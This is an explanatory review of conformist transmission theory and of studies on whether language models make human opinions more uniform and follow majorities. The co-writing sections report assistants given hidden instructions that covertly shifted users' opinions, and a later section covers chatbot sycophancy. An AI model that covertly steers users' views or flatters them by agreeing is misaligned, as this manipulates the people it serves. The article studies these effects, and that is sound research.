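# Conformist transmission and the homogenization of opinions and norms by language models

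## The theory of conformist transmission since 1985 and its evidence in people

Conformist transmission is a form of social learning in which the learner copies the most common of several behaviours or beliefs with a probability higher than its share of the population. If 60% of a village plant maize and a newcomer has a 65% chance of planting it too, the newcomer's learning is conformist. The term comes from cultural evolution, a field that studies how habits, beliefs and norms spread through populations, often using mathematics borrowed from genetics. The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the environmental scientist Peter Richerson modelled the idea in *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985). They wanted to explain why members of a group resemble one another while neighbouring groups stay different even though they trade and intermarry. Other researchers later applied the model to AI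 language models, but its logic and most of its evidence concern people.

### The copying rules

Jansson (2026), in *Modelling cultural evolution*, starts with the example of a couple choosing a restaurant in an unfamiliar town. Suppose an Italian restaurant has 60 guests and a Thai one has 40. If the couple picks a guest at random and copies that guest's choice, they go to the Italian with a probability of 0.6. This is unbiased, or proportional, copying. If everyone copies this way, each restaurant's share of guests stays the same, apart from chance variation. In conformist transmission, the couple gives the larger crowd extra weight and chooses the Italian with a probability above 0.6. Another couple may like Thai food and choose the Thai restaurant with a probability above 0.4, regardless of how many guests it has. This is a content bias, a preference for a variant (one of several competing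 forms of a behaviour, belief or norm) because of what it is.

Proportional and conformist copying are easy to confuse because in both, most newcomers join the majority. Proportional copiers join a 60% majority 60% of the time, so the majority stays the same size. It grows only if newcomers join it more than 60% of the time, as conformist copiers do.

Psychologists mostly use "conformity" in a different sense from Boyd and Richerson's. In the 1950s Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched a reference line. On their own they erred less than 1% of the time. Among actors who all gave the same wrong answer, they erred more than a third of the time, according to the summary in *The illusion of conformity*. Asch's subjects could see the right answer and gave it up, at least aloud, whereas a conformist learner in Boyd and Richerson's sense may have had no view to give up. *Decoding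 the Dynamics of Cultural Change*, a review of how migrants take on the habits of a new society, adds that the psychologists' term covers momentary changes and does not require people to copy a majority at a rate above its share. Asch's basic experiment could not have detected such copying, because his majority was unanimous and no rate can exceed 100%.

### Boyd and Richerson's model

The simplest version has two variants, A and B, and a learner who looks at three people picked at random. Three is the smallest number that can split into a majority and a minority. The share of the population that has A is p. A conformity coefficient, D, sets how far the learner departs from proportional copying. At D = 0 the learner copies proportionally, and at D = 1 the learner always adopts the variant that most of the three have. Alex Mesoudi's online tutorial *Model 5* lays out the possible cases, which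 reduce to four.

| People with A among the three | Chance of that sample | Chance that the learner adopts A |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | p³ | 1 |
| 2 | 3p²(1 − p) | (2 + D)/3 |
| 1 | 3p(1 − p)² | (1 − D)/3 |
| 0 | (1 − p)³ | 0 |

Multiply the last two columns, add up the rows, and the share of A in the next round is

p' = p + D p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

When D = 0, the added term is zero and p does not change. When D is positive, the term has the same sign as 2p − 1, so A becomes more common if more than half the population has it and less common if fewer than half do.

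If p = 0.6 and D = 0.5, the added term is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.024, which raises A's share to 0.624. Applying the equation twice more raises it to 0.653 and then 0.688. Each increase is larger than the last because the added term grows with A's lead, until A's share passes about 79% and the increases start to shrink.

A plot of p' against p gives the S-shaped curve characteristic of the bias, which differs from the S-curve that shows an innovation spreading over time. Proportional copying gives a straight diagonal. The conformist curve runs below the diagonal when A is in the minority and above it when A is in the majority, and it meets the diagonal at 0, 0.5 and 1. The population stops changing at those three points, but the midpoint is unstable. The slope there is 1 + D/2, so with D = 0.5 a lead of one percentage point grows to 1.25 points after one round. The slope at the two ends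 is 1 − D, so with the same D a rare variant loses about half its followers each round. Given time and no opposing force, even a weak bias therefore leads the whole population to adopt whichever variant was ahead at the start.

Averaging across populations can hide the effect of conformity. In Mesoudi's tutorial, ten simulated populations of 1,000 people each start near an even split between A and B, with the strength of conformity, D, set to 1. Some populations end up all A and others all B, so the mean frequency of A across the ten stays around 0.5, as it does when nobody has any bias.

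For more than two variants, modellers often use a power form. Each variant's share is raised to a power a, and the results are rescaled to add up to 1:

pᵢ' = pᵢᵃ / (p₁ᵃ + p₂ᵃ + … + pₖᵃ)

Here a = 1 is proportional copying and anything above 1 is conformist. With a = 2, shares of 40%, 30% and 30% become about 47%, 26.5% and 26.5% in the next round, so the leading variant gains although it never had a majority. For two variants, the slope at the midpoint is a, so a = 1.25 matches D = 0.5 there, and both equations take p = 0.6 to 0.624. They differ more near p = 0 and p = 1. A variant held by 1% of people falls to about 0.5% in Boyd and Richerson's version and to about 0.3% in the power form. When Jansson simulated an evening with five restaurants, proportional copying produced uneven crowds, but the busiest restaurant changed over time. With the power above 1, one restaurant came to dominate.

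### Why such a bias might evolve

The argument for the bias is that majorities are more often right than individuals. Suppose each person in a population has a 70% chance of picking the better of two behaviours. A learner who copies one person at random gets the better behaviour 70% of the time, while one who follows the majority of three gets it 78.4% of the time, as the equation gives for p = 0.7 and D = 1. Boyd and Richerson showed in 1985 that natural selection could favour following the majority where people migrate between places where the most useful behaviour differs, since the locally useful behaviour tends to be the common one.

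The anthropologist John Tooby objected that when the environment changes, the newly useful behaviour is rare, so conformists would eliminate it. Henrich and Boyd (1998), in *The Evolution of Conformist Transmission and the Emergence of Between-Group Differences*, built a simulation to answer him. They divided a population into groups, each living in one of two environments, and a different behaviour gave a slight survival advantage in each environment. In every generation, people copied the previous generation, had a chance to learn from imperfect evidence of their own, sometimes migrated, and then survived or died. They inherited two traits, their reliance on copying and the strength of their conformity (D), in 400 combinations. At the start, 99.99% of them relied entirely on their own learning. Henrich and Boyd ran 152 simulations of up to 300,000 generations, varying one at a time the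 accuracy of individual learning, the migration rate, the number of groups and the chance that the environment would change.

Conformism evolved under almost all conditions. With 2% migration, D settled just below 1 when the environment flipped in anything from 2% to 20% of generations. It stayed above 0.8 until the flip rate reached about 40%, then collapsed. Reliance on copying fell much sooner, from 67% of learning at a 2% flip rate to 20% at a 30% flip rate. So in fast-changing environments people copied little, but when they did copy, they followed the majority. Given at least a little migration, Henrich and Boyd found no condition in which copying became important and conformism did not.

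That is a strong answer to Tooby within the model, but the model has only two behaviours, one of which is always better, and no option to copy successful people. Nakahashi, Wakano and Henrich (2012) added learners who copy whoever gets the best payoff, and found that variation between places strongly favours conformist transmission while variation over time does not. Henrich co-wrote both papers, and the later results support only part of the earlier claim.

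### Whether it keeps groups different

The 1998 simulations tested when conformist bias evolves. Henrich and Boyd supported their claim about group differences with an argument, using bride price as an example. Two neighbouring cultures disagree about the proper sum, and in each generation 5% of people in each culture copy their view from the other culture. Under unbiased copying, the gap between the two averages shrinks by 10% per generation. (Henrich and Boyd write 5%, which would be correct if the 5% copied from a pool of both cultures.) At either rate, the gap mostly disappears within a few dozen generations, but many real cultural boundaries have lasted despite a great deal of mixing.

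Henrich and Boyd also argued against the view that groups differ because their environments do. After 1820 the Nuer of southern Sudan conquered land from the neighbouring Dinka. The two peoples had the same technology and lived in similar environments, yet the Dinka kept about nine cows per bull and the Nuer two. More than a century later, no Nuer had become Dinka. The example is evidence against the environment as the cause, but it does not show that conformist copying was responsible. Henrich and Boyd accept that punishment of deviants could also maintain a norm, as could the difficulty of switching from one workable way of life to another.

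Mesoudi's *Model 7* simulates two groups, one starting entirely with variant A and the other entirely with B. With migration alone, both end at half A and half B, even if only 1% of people move each round. With 5% migration and a modest conformity strength (D) of 0.2, the groups stay different, at roughly 86% and 14% A. That D is only slightly above the minimum needed. In the equations behind the simulation, a difference lasts only if D exceeds 3m/(1 − m), where m is the share of people who move, which gives a threshold of about 0.16 for 5% migration. Below the threshold, a small drift in a common direction is enough to tip both groups toward the same variant, and conformity then eliminates the other variant instead of preserving the difference.

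Denton, Ram and colleagues (2020), in *Cultural evolution of conformity and anticonformity*, revisited the 1985 analysis and reached the similar but more general conclusion that conformity does not always preserve differences between groups that exchange migrants. They also let learners observe more than three people, so a learner can conform to some majorities and avoid others. This creates new equilibria at which several variants can coexist. Under strong anticonformity, a preference for the rarer variant, the variants' shares can cycle or change chaotically. The result that the most common variant takes over therefore depends partly on the choice of three role models.

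According to *Norm reinforcement, not conformity or environmental factors*, recent theory indicates that people's cognitive biases towards particular variants (content bias) can greatly weaken the power of conformist transmission to maintain arbitrary traditions. Conformist transmission could still cause lasting group differences, but this depends on its strength, the rate of mixing, and the absence of a strong pull towards one variant. These conditions need measuring in each case.

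### Opinions on a scale

Restaurants and bride prices are separate options, but many opinions lie on a scale, where "majority" needs a new meaning. Models of opinion commonly assume that people move towards the average of what they hear. If five people say 0 and five say 100, a learner who follows the average says 50, a view that none of the ten holds.

Denton, Feldman and Johannemann (2026), in *Conformity to popular, not average, opinions*, define conformity as a preference for opinions that lie close to other opinions. Their learner measures how near each observed opinion is to its closest neighbours and favours those in dense clusters. If opinions cluster near 0 and near 100, the learner would pick something near one of those values.

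They tested this on data from an earlier experiment by Abdullah Almaatouq and colleagues, in which about 1,400 people estimated correlations in scatter plots, and most of them saw up to three other people's answers and could revise their own. Denton and her co-authors fitted the models to about 9,900 of these revisions and tested them on a similar number. On their preferred measure of fit, cluster-copying beat averaging in all five conditions, and people gave their own first estimate between three and nine times the weight of anyone else's. The result is less clear on other measures of fit. When the models were scored by the mean or the median, they mostly put far more weight on people's own estimates, apparently in part because participants left their first answer unchanged in some rounds. Where that weight was large, the conformity coefficient was negative.

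Averaging and cluster-copying both pull people's opinions together, but they affect a population differently. Averaging pulls people towards the middle, and in simulations with 100 agents it quickly removed polarization. Cluster-copying pulls people towards opinions that many people already hold. In the simulations, it kept more of the polarization and often moved the average opinion towards one end of the scale sooner. When there was a correct answer and agents could seek out more accurate neighbours, cluster-copying left the group further from the truth than averaging did.

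### Do people copy this way?

Theory gives reasons to expect a conformist bias, but for a long time experiments mostly found little of it. In an early computer-based study by Richard McElreath and colleagues, most participants ignored others' choices, and the rest copied proportionally or with a slight conformist bias. Julie Coultas observed whether people in a computer room would imitate an odd habit, balancing the keyboard cover on top of the computer. They copied it disproportionately only when a very large majority was already doing it.

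In *Evidence for Weak or Linear Conformity but Not for Hyper-Conformity*, Claidière, Bowler and Whiten (2012) tested for conformist transmission, which they call "hyper-conformity", among visitors to Edinburgh Zoo. Signs at a desk in the zoo's primate research centre invited visitors to answer questions such as "What do scientists do?" by writing or drawing on a card, for the chance to win a small prize. Sixteen sample cards hung above the desk, of which 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% were written and the rest drawn. The researchers ran seven sessions at each level and collected 1,105 cards, of which 738 were good enough to analyse.

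Visitors clearly followed the display. When none of the samples were written, 38% of answers were written, compared with 69% when half the samples were. But the response was close to a straight line, and its slight bend was the opposite of the S-shaped curve that conformist transmission predicts. The share of written answers rose by about half a percentage point for each percentage-point increase in the share of written samples, whereas fully proportional copying would produce a full point. This is roughly what would happen if half the visitors copied a random card and the other half chose for themselves, with a preference for writing.

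Claidière and colleagues then calculated what would happen if each session's answers became the next session's display. Starting from drawings alone, the share of writing would rise to roughly 80%. A modest preference combined with ordinary copying can therefore make a population much more alike without any conformist bias. But the share would stop rising there, and every zoo with the same visitors would reach the same level regardless of its initial display. Conformist transmission continues towards 100%, and can lead one zoo to writing and another to drawing. Distinguishing the two requires comparing several groups with different starting points, because a rise in similarity within one group could result from either process.

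An S-shaped curve can also appear without conformist bias. In *Conformity cannot be identified based on population-level signatures*, Acerbi, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2016) simulated populations of 100 under ten learning rules, 1,000 times each, and checked whether an S-curve or a straight line better described the link between a variant's share and the chance of copying it. The S-curve fitted better for two rules with a true conformist bias, but also for two rules without one. In one of these, everyone copied at random from the same five people, and a group of five is usually more lopsided than the population it comes from. In the other, people preferred one variant. The evidence for an S-curve over a straight line was stronger for both of these rules than for one of the two conformist rules.

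Paul Smaldino and colleagues disputed these scenarios. Acerbi and colleagues replied in *Bugs and features. A reply to Smaldino et al. (2017)* (2017) that they had never called the curve worthless, but had only said that other mechanisms can produce it. This claim is hard to fault, and it casts doubt on any study that infers conformist bias from population data without ruling out favourites and influential individuals.

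Experiments that track individual choices avoid much of this problem, and several have found the bias. Mesoudi's tutorial lists three, among them *The when and who of social learning and conformist transmission* (2016) by Michael Muthukrishna, Thomas Morgan and Joseph Henrich. *Copy-the-majority of instances or individuals?* (2019), by Morgan, Acerbi and van Leeuwen, describes another. Adults judged whether rotated shapes matched, saw what the rest of their group had decided, and could then change their answer. After statistical controls for exposure to the task, participants moved to the majority's answer at a rate higher than the majority's share of the group, most clearly when they saw more than ten other people. Acerbi and van Leeuwen had co-written the sceptical paper three years earlier, but here they and Morgan call the older evidence mixed and the recent evidence consistently favourable.

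People do seem to have a conformist bias when they face a hard question and can see how a large group has voted. Whether the bias extends much beyond those conditions is far less certain. As Acerbi and colleagues pointed out, the experiments that found it let participants see a tally on a screen instantly and without any effort, and attempts to detect it in everyday settings have mostly failed.

Outside the laboratory, learners have to estimate how common each behaviour is, and their estimates can be systematically wrong. Morgan and colleagues give the example of a behaviour that 26% of people perform, each three times as often as each of the other 74% performs the alternative. It then makes up 51% of the instances an observer sees. Conformists will abandon the behaviour if they go by the number of people who perform it, but all of them will eventually adopt it if they go by how often they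 see it.

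## Since 2023: whether language models make people's opinions more alike

Boyd and Richerson's learners copy other people. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, many people have also asked questions of language models, which learn from a huge collection of text which words tend to follow which. If that text contains a range of views, a model's answer is something like a sample of them. The sample might over-represent the majority view, and people's own opinions might then move towards that view. Most research since 2023 has concerned this possible change in people's opinions.

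### How a model could amplify a majority

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible token. Software then raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is a setting called temperature, rescales the results to add up to 1, and draws a token at random with those probabilities. This is the power form of conformist bias with a = 1/T. At T = 1 the probabilities don't change. When T is below 1, probability shifts from unlikely tokens to likely ones.

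Suppose a town splits 60/40 on a yes-or-no question, and a model gives "yes" a probability of 60%. At a temperature of 0.5, the software squares the two probabilities, giving 0.36 and 0.16, and after rescaling the model answers "yes" 69% of the time. If people take 30% of their cues from the model and otherwise copy one another in proportion to how common each answer is, the majority rises to about 62.8% in one round, even though nobody in the town has a conformist bias. If the model never changed, the majority would rise gradually to 69% and stop. It would go further only if developers retrained the model on the town's new opinions.

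This illustration makes generous assumptions. It treats an answer as a single word, but a real opinion may take a paragraph and can be worded in many ways, so squaring the probability of each token does not square the share of each opinion. It also assumes that the model's probabilities match the town's views exactly. T = 0.5 is fairly low. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, used 0.85, which would turn a 60% majority into only 61.7%. The 30% is also invented, though it is not absurd. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a set of faces looked more happy or more sad, and changed their answer on about 33% of the trials in which an AI disagreed. People probably hold their political opinions more firmly than their judgments about faces.

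### One source for many groups

Conformist bias can keep groups different because people conform to the majority in their own group, whereas a model that everyone uses exposes them all to the same majority. In this example, two groups are of equal size, and 70% of one and 40% of the other favour some policy, so 55% favour it overall. As before, people take 30% of their cues from the source in the left-hand column and copy their own group proportionally for the rest.

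| Source of the cues | First group after one round | Second group after one round | Gap | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each group's own views, sharpened as at T = 0.5 | 74% | 37% | 37 points | 56% |
| One shared model, T = 1 | 65.5% | 44.5% | 21 points | 55% |
| One shared model, T = 0.5 | 67% | 46% | 21 points | 56.5% |

The groups drift apart with local majorities, because the policy is popular in one and unpopular in the other. A shared model moves both towards the pooled majority and shrinks the gap from 30 points to 21, whichever temperature is used. Sharing a source is therefore enough to make groups more alike, even if the source matches the population exactly, and conformist sharpening adds only the rise in overall support. Evidence that AI users in different places are becoming more similar does not, then, show that the AI amplifies majorities.

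### Writing with an opinionated assistant

All of this depends on people changing their opinions when a model offers them a view. Jakesch and his co-authors tested this by asking 1,506 Americans to reply to a mock Reddit post about whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote unaided. The others saw suggested text from GPT-3, an OpenAI model, and could accept it word by word. For one group, hidden instructions made the model argue that social media is good for society, and for another, that it is bad.

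Participants with an assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue in their posts for the view it was set up to favour. On average they wrote 63% of their sentences without its help, so they were not simply accepting every suggestion. In a survey after the task, 45% of those with the favourable assistant agreed that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. On the full answer scale, this was a small effect of about a fifth of a standard deviation. The critical assistant shifted opinions by a similar amount in the other direction. Few people noticed the slant. Even among participants who held the opposite view to the assistant's, only 30% said its suggestions were unbalanced.

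The 2023 experiment covered one mild topic, and the researchers did not measure opinions beforehand. Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch, Naaman and others addressed both weaknesses in two further experiments, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the design. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in education, some with suggestions from a model that favoured it. A separate group read the model's arguments as a list before writing. The suggestions shifted people's opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale relative to the control group, a stronger effect than the list had. Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested words.

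In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers had recorded their opinions weeks earlier. People who wrote with a biased assistant moved towards its position, while the control group did not move. Warning participants about the bias before or after the task made no difference, as Naaman told Scientific American in *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

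It is not known how long such shifts last. AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (May 2023) reported that the team was looking into this, but the 2026 experiments again measured only short-term effects. The experiments also do not show majority copying, because the researchers chose the model's slant. They establish that a model can influence its users, but not which views an ordinary model would shift them toward. A shift in one direction also does not necessarily make people more alike. If most people oppose a policy and a model persuades some of them to support it, opinion becomes more evenly divided.

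### Ordinary conversations

Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) measured the variety of opinions directly in *DeliberationBench*, using models not told to take a side. They had 4,088 Americans each chat with one of six popular models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three quarters discussed policy proposals on subjects such as voting rules, taxes, energy or AI chatbots, and the rest talked about travel. The policy conversations lasted ten minutes on average. Afterwards, 44% of the participants in them said the chat had changed their views, and individual answers had moved by about one point on a 0 to 10 scale.

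Opinions did not become more alike after participants talked to a model. Their standard deviation, a measure of spread, rose by about 0.1 points, though the difference from the travel group was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). The average gap between Democrats and Republicans barely changed. The proposals came from earlier deliberative polls, in which randomly chosen citizens read balanced material and discussed it in small groups. In those polls, by contrast, both the spread and the party gap had shrunk.

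This is the best evidence so far against the fear that chatbots make people's opinions more alike, but it covers only a single conversation. Spread is also an imperfect measure of conformity, because when people move towards popular positions near the two ends of a scale, their opinions become more spread out even as fewer distinct opinions remain. Counting how many people held each position would be more informative.

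One reason for the result may be that a chatbot does not give everyone the same answer. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), people discussed a motion with a chatbot whose initial stance was far from theirs. The chatbot's stance moved by 1.2 points on the answer scale, while the participants moved only 0.12 points more than people who had only read statements, which was not a significant difference. A model that drifts towards each user's view does not closely match the shared source in the table above, and may leave disagreements unchanged.

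The model's instructions also matter. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) reports a simulation of group discussions in which a model told to be neutral changed the outcome least. In like-minded groups, it pulled opinions away from the extremes, and so against the local majority. The model had the most impact when it received users' profiles. A neutral model used this way could make groups more alike by moderating each of them, without any conformist copying.

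### Indian and American writers

*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) reports the experiment closest to the two-group example. The experiment included 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had each lived in only one country. They wrote in English about their favourite food, public figure and festival, and wrote an email asking their boss for leave. About half received suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was not instructed to favour either culture.

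The researchers converted each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compared the lists, with identical texts scoring 1. The average similarity between Indian and American texts was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it. Texts from the same country also became more alike, but by less. To find the direction of the change, the researchers compared the AI-assisted texts of each nationality with the unaided texts of the other. AI moved Indian writing toward unaided American writing more than it moved American writing toward unaided Indian writing, although both effects were small.

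A classifier that guessed the writer's country was right 90.6% of the time for texts written without AI and 83.5% for those written with it. For the emails alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. The emails mention no national dishes or festivals, so the AI's suggestions must have affected style as well as subject. Indians who wrote about Diwali without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi, while those who used AI were more likely to write about family gatherings and warmth.

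Whether the suggestions changed people's preferences is less clear. The AI always suggested pizza or sushi first for food, and Christmas first for festivals. No Indian in the control group chose sushi, and three did with AI. The share choosing Christmas was nearly the same, at 3 of 24 without AI and 5 of 36 with it. Indian public figures made up 54% of choices without AI and 44% with it, but in groups this small the difference could easily be due to chance.

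India has about four times as many people as the United States, so a model that amplified the majority view of the two countries combined would have suggested Indian things first. GPT-4o offered Indian suggestions once the writer had supplied some Indian context. Its defaults could still reflect a majority among its training texts, but that is not the majority in the two-group example.

### Style, ideas and information

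The evidence of growing uniformity is stronger for style than for opinions. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026) analysed over 880,000 texts. After ChatGPT's release, the complexity of writing varied less in Reddit stories, local news and computer science abstracts, though variation among the abstracts was already falling. Greater AI use predicted later declines in variation on Reddit and in the abstracts, but not significantly in the news, where editors already impose a common style.

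Sourati and his co-authors also had three models polish texts that people had written before ChatGPT existed, so that other changes over time could not affect the comparison. Across several kinds of writing, the variation in complexity fell by 21–50%, while 87% of the rewritten texts scored above 0.95 for similarity in meaning to the original. This score may be too coarse to detect a slightly softened opinion. Still, people's writing styles can evidently become more alike even when what they say remains different.

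Ideas fall somewhere between style and opinion. In *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026) combined 61 results from 19 studies of people doing creative work with and without AI, and found that work done with AI was more similar from one person to another. *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), the conference version of the analysis, reports a small average effect of a third of a standard deviation. The effect was larger when people had to solve a defined problem, such as improving public transport, than in open-ended tasks, such as listing uses for a paperclip. It may persist after people stop using the AI, but the evidence for this comes from only a few of the studies.

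In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) measured the variety of information in language models' answers. They asked 27 systems released between late 2022 and 2025 about 155 topics, using 200 phrasings per topic. They broke the answers into about 70 million claims, grouped those with the same meaning, and calculated the effective number of claims, which is the number of equally common claims that would give the same variety. On this measure, a 60/40 split between two claims counts as 1.96 claims, and the 69/31 split that T = 0.5 produces counts as 1.85.

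Answers have grown more varied since the early systems in every model family except Alibaba's Qwen, but every system's answers were still less varied than web search results. The top 40 Google results averaged 3,110 effective claims per topic, 18.7% more than the 2,621 from GPT-5, the most varied system. Few people read 40 pages on a topic or ask about it in 200 ways, so the comparison describes what a whole population of users would encounter. Larger models gave less varied answers than smaller ones, and letting a model consult web pages increased the variety. The researchers set the temperature to 1, so low temperature cannot explain the gap, although a second setting excluded the least likely tokens at each step.

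### Conformist amplification and its rivals

*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) argues that predicting the next token inherently favours common patterns over rare ones. This is doubtful as a description of the initial training. The usual training score is best when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the data, so a model trained on a 60/40 split scores worse if it gives the majority more than 60%. Cultural evolution researchers would call this proportional copying. The conformist step would have to come later, from a low temperature or from further training. The review also cites evidence that changing the temperature alone does not restore the lost variety, which suggests that much of the narrowing is already in the probabilities.

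Further training could produce that narrowing through the preferences of human raters. Developers pay people to judge a model's answers, then adjust the model to give more of the kind those raters prefer. The review cites research showing that this makes writing less varied. USC Dornsife's *AI is changing more than your writing* adds that companies hire raters from many countries but train them to apply standardized Western criteria. Training on raters' preferences introduces a content bias, since it would favour the answers they prefer even if hardly anyone in the population gave them. Where the raters agree with the majority, the result looks the same as conformity.

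Another explanation is the make-up of the training data. Wright and his co-authors compared the models' claims about eight countries with Wikipedia. For five of the countries, the claims reflected the English version significantly more than the local-language version, and for none did they reflect it significantly less. A model can copy its data in exact proportion and still push users towards a view that most of them do not hold, if the people who hold it write more of the text. GPT-4o's suggestions of Christmas and pizza fit this account well.

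Finally, so many people use the same few models that the shared-source effect in the table may be enough to make their opinions more alike. Switching between models may not do much to prevent this. *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett gave the same creativity tests to 22 models and 102 people, and the models' answers were much more alike than the people's. In the policy conversations, Hewitt and colleagues likewise found no significant overall differences in how the six models changed opinions.

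To separate these explanations, researchers would have to vary how common a view is while keeping its content fixed. They could train copies of one model on texts in which 20, 40, 60 or 80% of writers support an invented policy, then compare the share of supportive answers with the share of supportive texts. If the model copied views in proportion, the two shares would be equal. If it were conformist, the share of supportive answers would be lower than the share of supportive texts when most writers opposed the policy, and higher when most supported it. If it favored the policy itself, the share of supportive answers would be higher even when most writers opposed it. Researchers could then let people use these models, with some groups sharing one and others each having their own, to measure how much of any change in opinion came from the shared source.

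None of these studies varies how popular a view is while keeping its content fixed. The 2023 co-writing experiment varied the content, while the popularity of the two views stayed the same. Its control group was almost evenly split, with 35% calling social media good for society and 33% disagreeing, and the assistant moved people about equally well in either direction. People would therefore probably follow a model that exaggerated the majority view, but the experiment cannot show whether models exaggerate it.

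## Since 2024: language models that follow the majority

A majority view can appear in a language model's training text or in its current context. Since 2024, researchers have shown models what other people or other models chose and measured how often the models made the same choice. Majority-following is any increase in a model's chance of choosing an option as more people or models choose it. This is a weaker tendency than conformist copying, and many of these experiments test only for majority-following.

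### Asch's experiment with models

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Conformity in Large Language Models*, tested four small open models with a version of Asch's conformity experiment that used factual questions instead of lines. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered correctly alone, then asked them again at the end of a dialogue in which up to nine participants had all given the same wrong answer. All four models switched to the wrong answer on some questions, more often when they had been less confident. When the participants gave assorted wrong answers instead, the accuracy of Llama 3, the only model tested this way, hardly fell, so the participants' agreement mattered rather than the dialogue itself.

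In *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents*, Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026) asked 12 open models which of two coloured squares matched a third, using only images that each model always got right alone. After seeing enough wrong answers from others, some models were wrong almost every time. The effect grew as the colours became harder to tell apart. It was also stronger when the researchers described the others as scientists or judges, and weaker when they described them as children or chatbots. Zhu and her colleagues' models conformed less when they were more confident, but these models did not do so consistently.

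Unanimous groups cannot reveal conformist copying, for the same reason as in Asch's basic experiment. Bellina and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5 32B with mixed groups. When half the others were wrong, the model almost always answered correctly, whereas a proportional copier relying only on the group's answers would have been wrong half the time. The model's own reading of the picture therefore strongly influenced its answers, and the test measures how far a group can override that reading.

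*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that all the frontier models tested (the most advanced of their time) conformed to the group. They conformed mainly when the group's answer was close to their own, and ten participants were often no more persuasive than five.

Zhu and colleagues reduced the effect by replacing the repeated wrong answers with a brief summary. This suggests that part of the effect comes from the repetition of a word in the prompt and may have little to do with other people. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) makes a similar claim.

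### Deferring to one user or to many

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or please its user. Like majority-following, it can replace a correct answer with a socially supported one, but the support comes from one person instead of a group. *Human-like Social Compliance in Large Language Models* (2026) presents conformity as "scaled sycophancy", in which five agreeing agents influence a model much as one authoritative user does. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) gives some reason to distinguish the two, since flattery and group agreement shifted models' internal activity in different directions.

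Agreeing with the user and following the majority can have opposite effects on the variety of opinions, even if the same mechanism causes both. In *Large Language Models are Echo Chambers*, Nehring, Gabryszak and colleagues (2024) gave five older chatbots 333 opinions adapted from tweets. On average, the chatbots agreed about three times as often as they disagreed. If such a chatbot served a town split 60/40 on some question and agreed equally readily with both sides, three quarters of the answers that took a side would match the user's view, and only 55% would favour the majority. Most people on both sides would hear their own opinion back, which could leave their differences intact. A chatbot that knew the town's split and followed the majority would instead give both sides mostly the same answer.

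### The majority force

In *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025) studied copying when there is no right answer. The study appeared as a preprint in 2024, and *Science Advances* published the final version in 2026. They simulated groups of AI agents, each running the same language model. Each agent started with one of two meaningless options. One agent at a time then saw a list of everyone else's current choices and chose again. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds and were not told to agree.

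If p is the share of the group that holds the first option, its lead is m = 2p − 1, which runs from −1 to 1. The chance that an agent chooses the first option closely followed

P = (tanh(βm) + 1)/2

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The fitted number β is the majority force. At β = 0 the agent in effect tosses a coin, and at very high β it always joins the majority.

Near an even split, tanh(βm) is about βm, so P is about 1/2 + β(p − 1/2). The slope of P against p is therefore about β, compared with 1 for proportional copying, so copying there is conformist only when β exceeds 1.

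| Share that holds the option | P at β = 0.8 | P at β = 1.5 | P at β = 3.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 57.9% | 64.6% | 81.8% |
| 80% | 72.3% | 85.8% | 98.9% |
| 95% | 80.8% | 93.7% | 99.9% |

With β = 0.8, agents follow the majority too weakly to sustain it, so the group drifts back towards an even split. With β = 1.5, a 60% majority grows to about 93%, and a 95% majority shrinks to the same level because agents still pick the other option now and then. Boyd and Richerson's learners never choose a variant that none of the individuals they learn from has, so their majorities can grow to 100%.

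Complete agreement requires these slips to be rare. In a unanimous group, an agent's chance of slipping is about e^(−2β), so a group of N agents averages fewer than one slip per round only if β exceeds half the natural logarithm of N, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

In groups of 50, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus reached full agreement in all 20 simulations, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did. More capable models generally had a higher β, and for most models β fell as the group grew. ScienceAlert's *1000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* reports that the published version puts the largest group that can reliably agree at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still reached agreement in groups of 1,000, the largest size tested. These limits are for full agreement, and copying remains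 conformist in groups well above them. By the formula for slips, the limit of 30 agents corresponds to a β of about 1.7.

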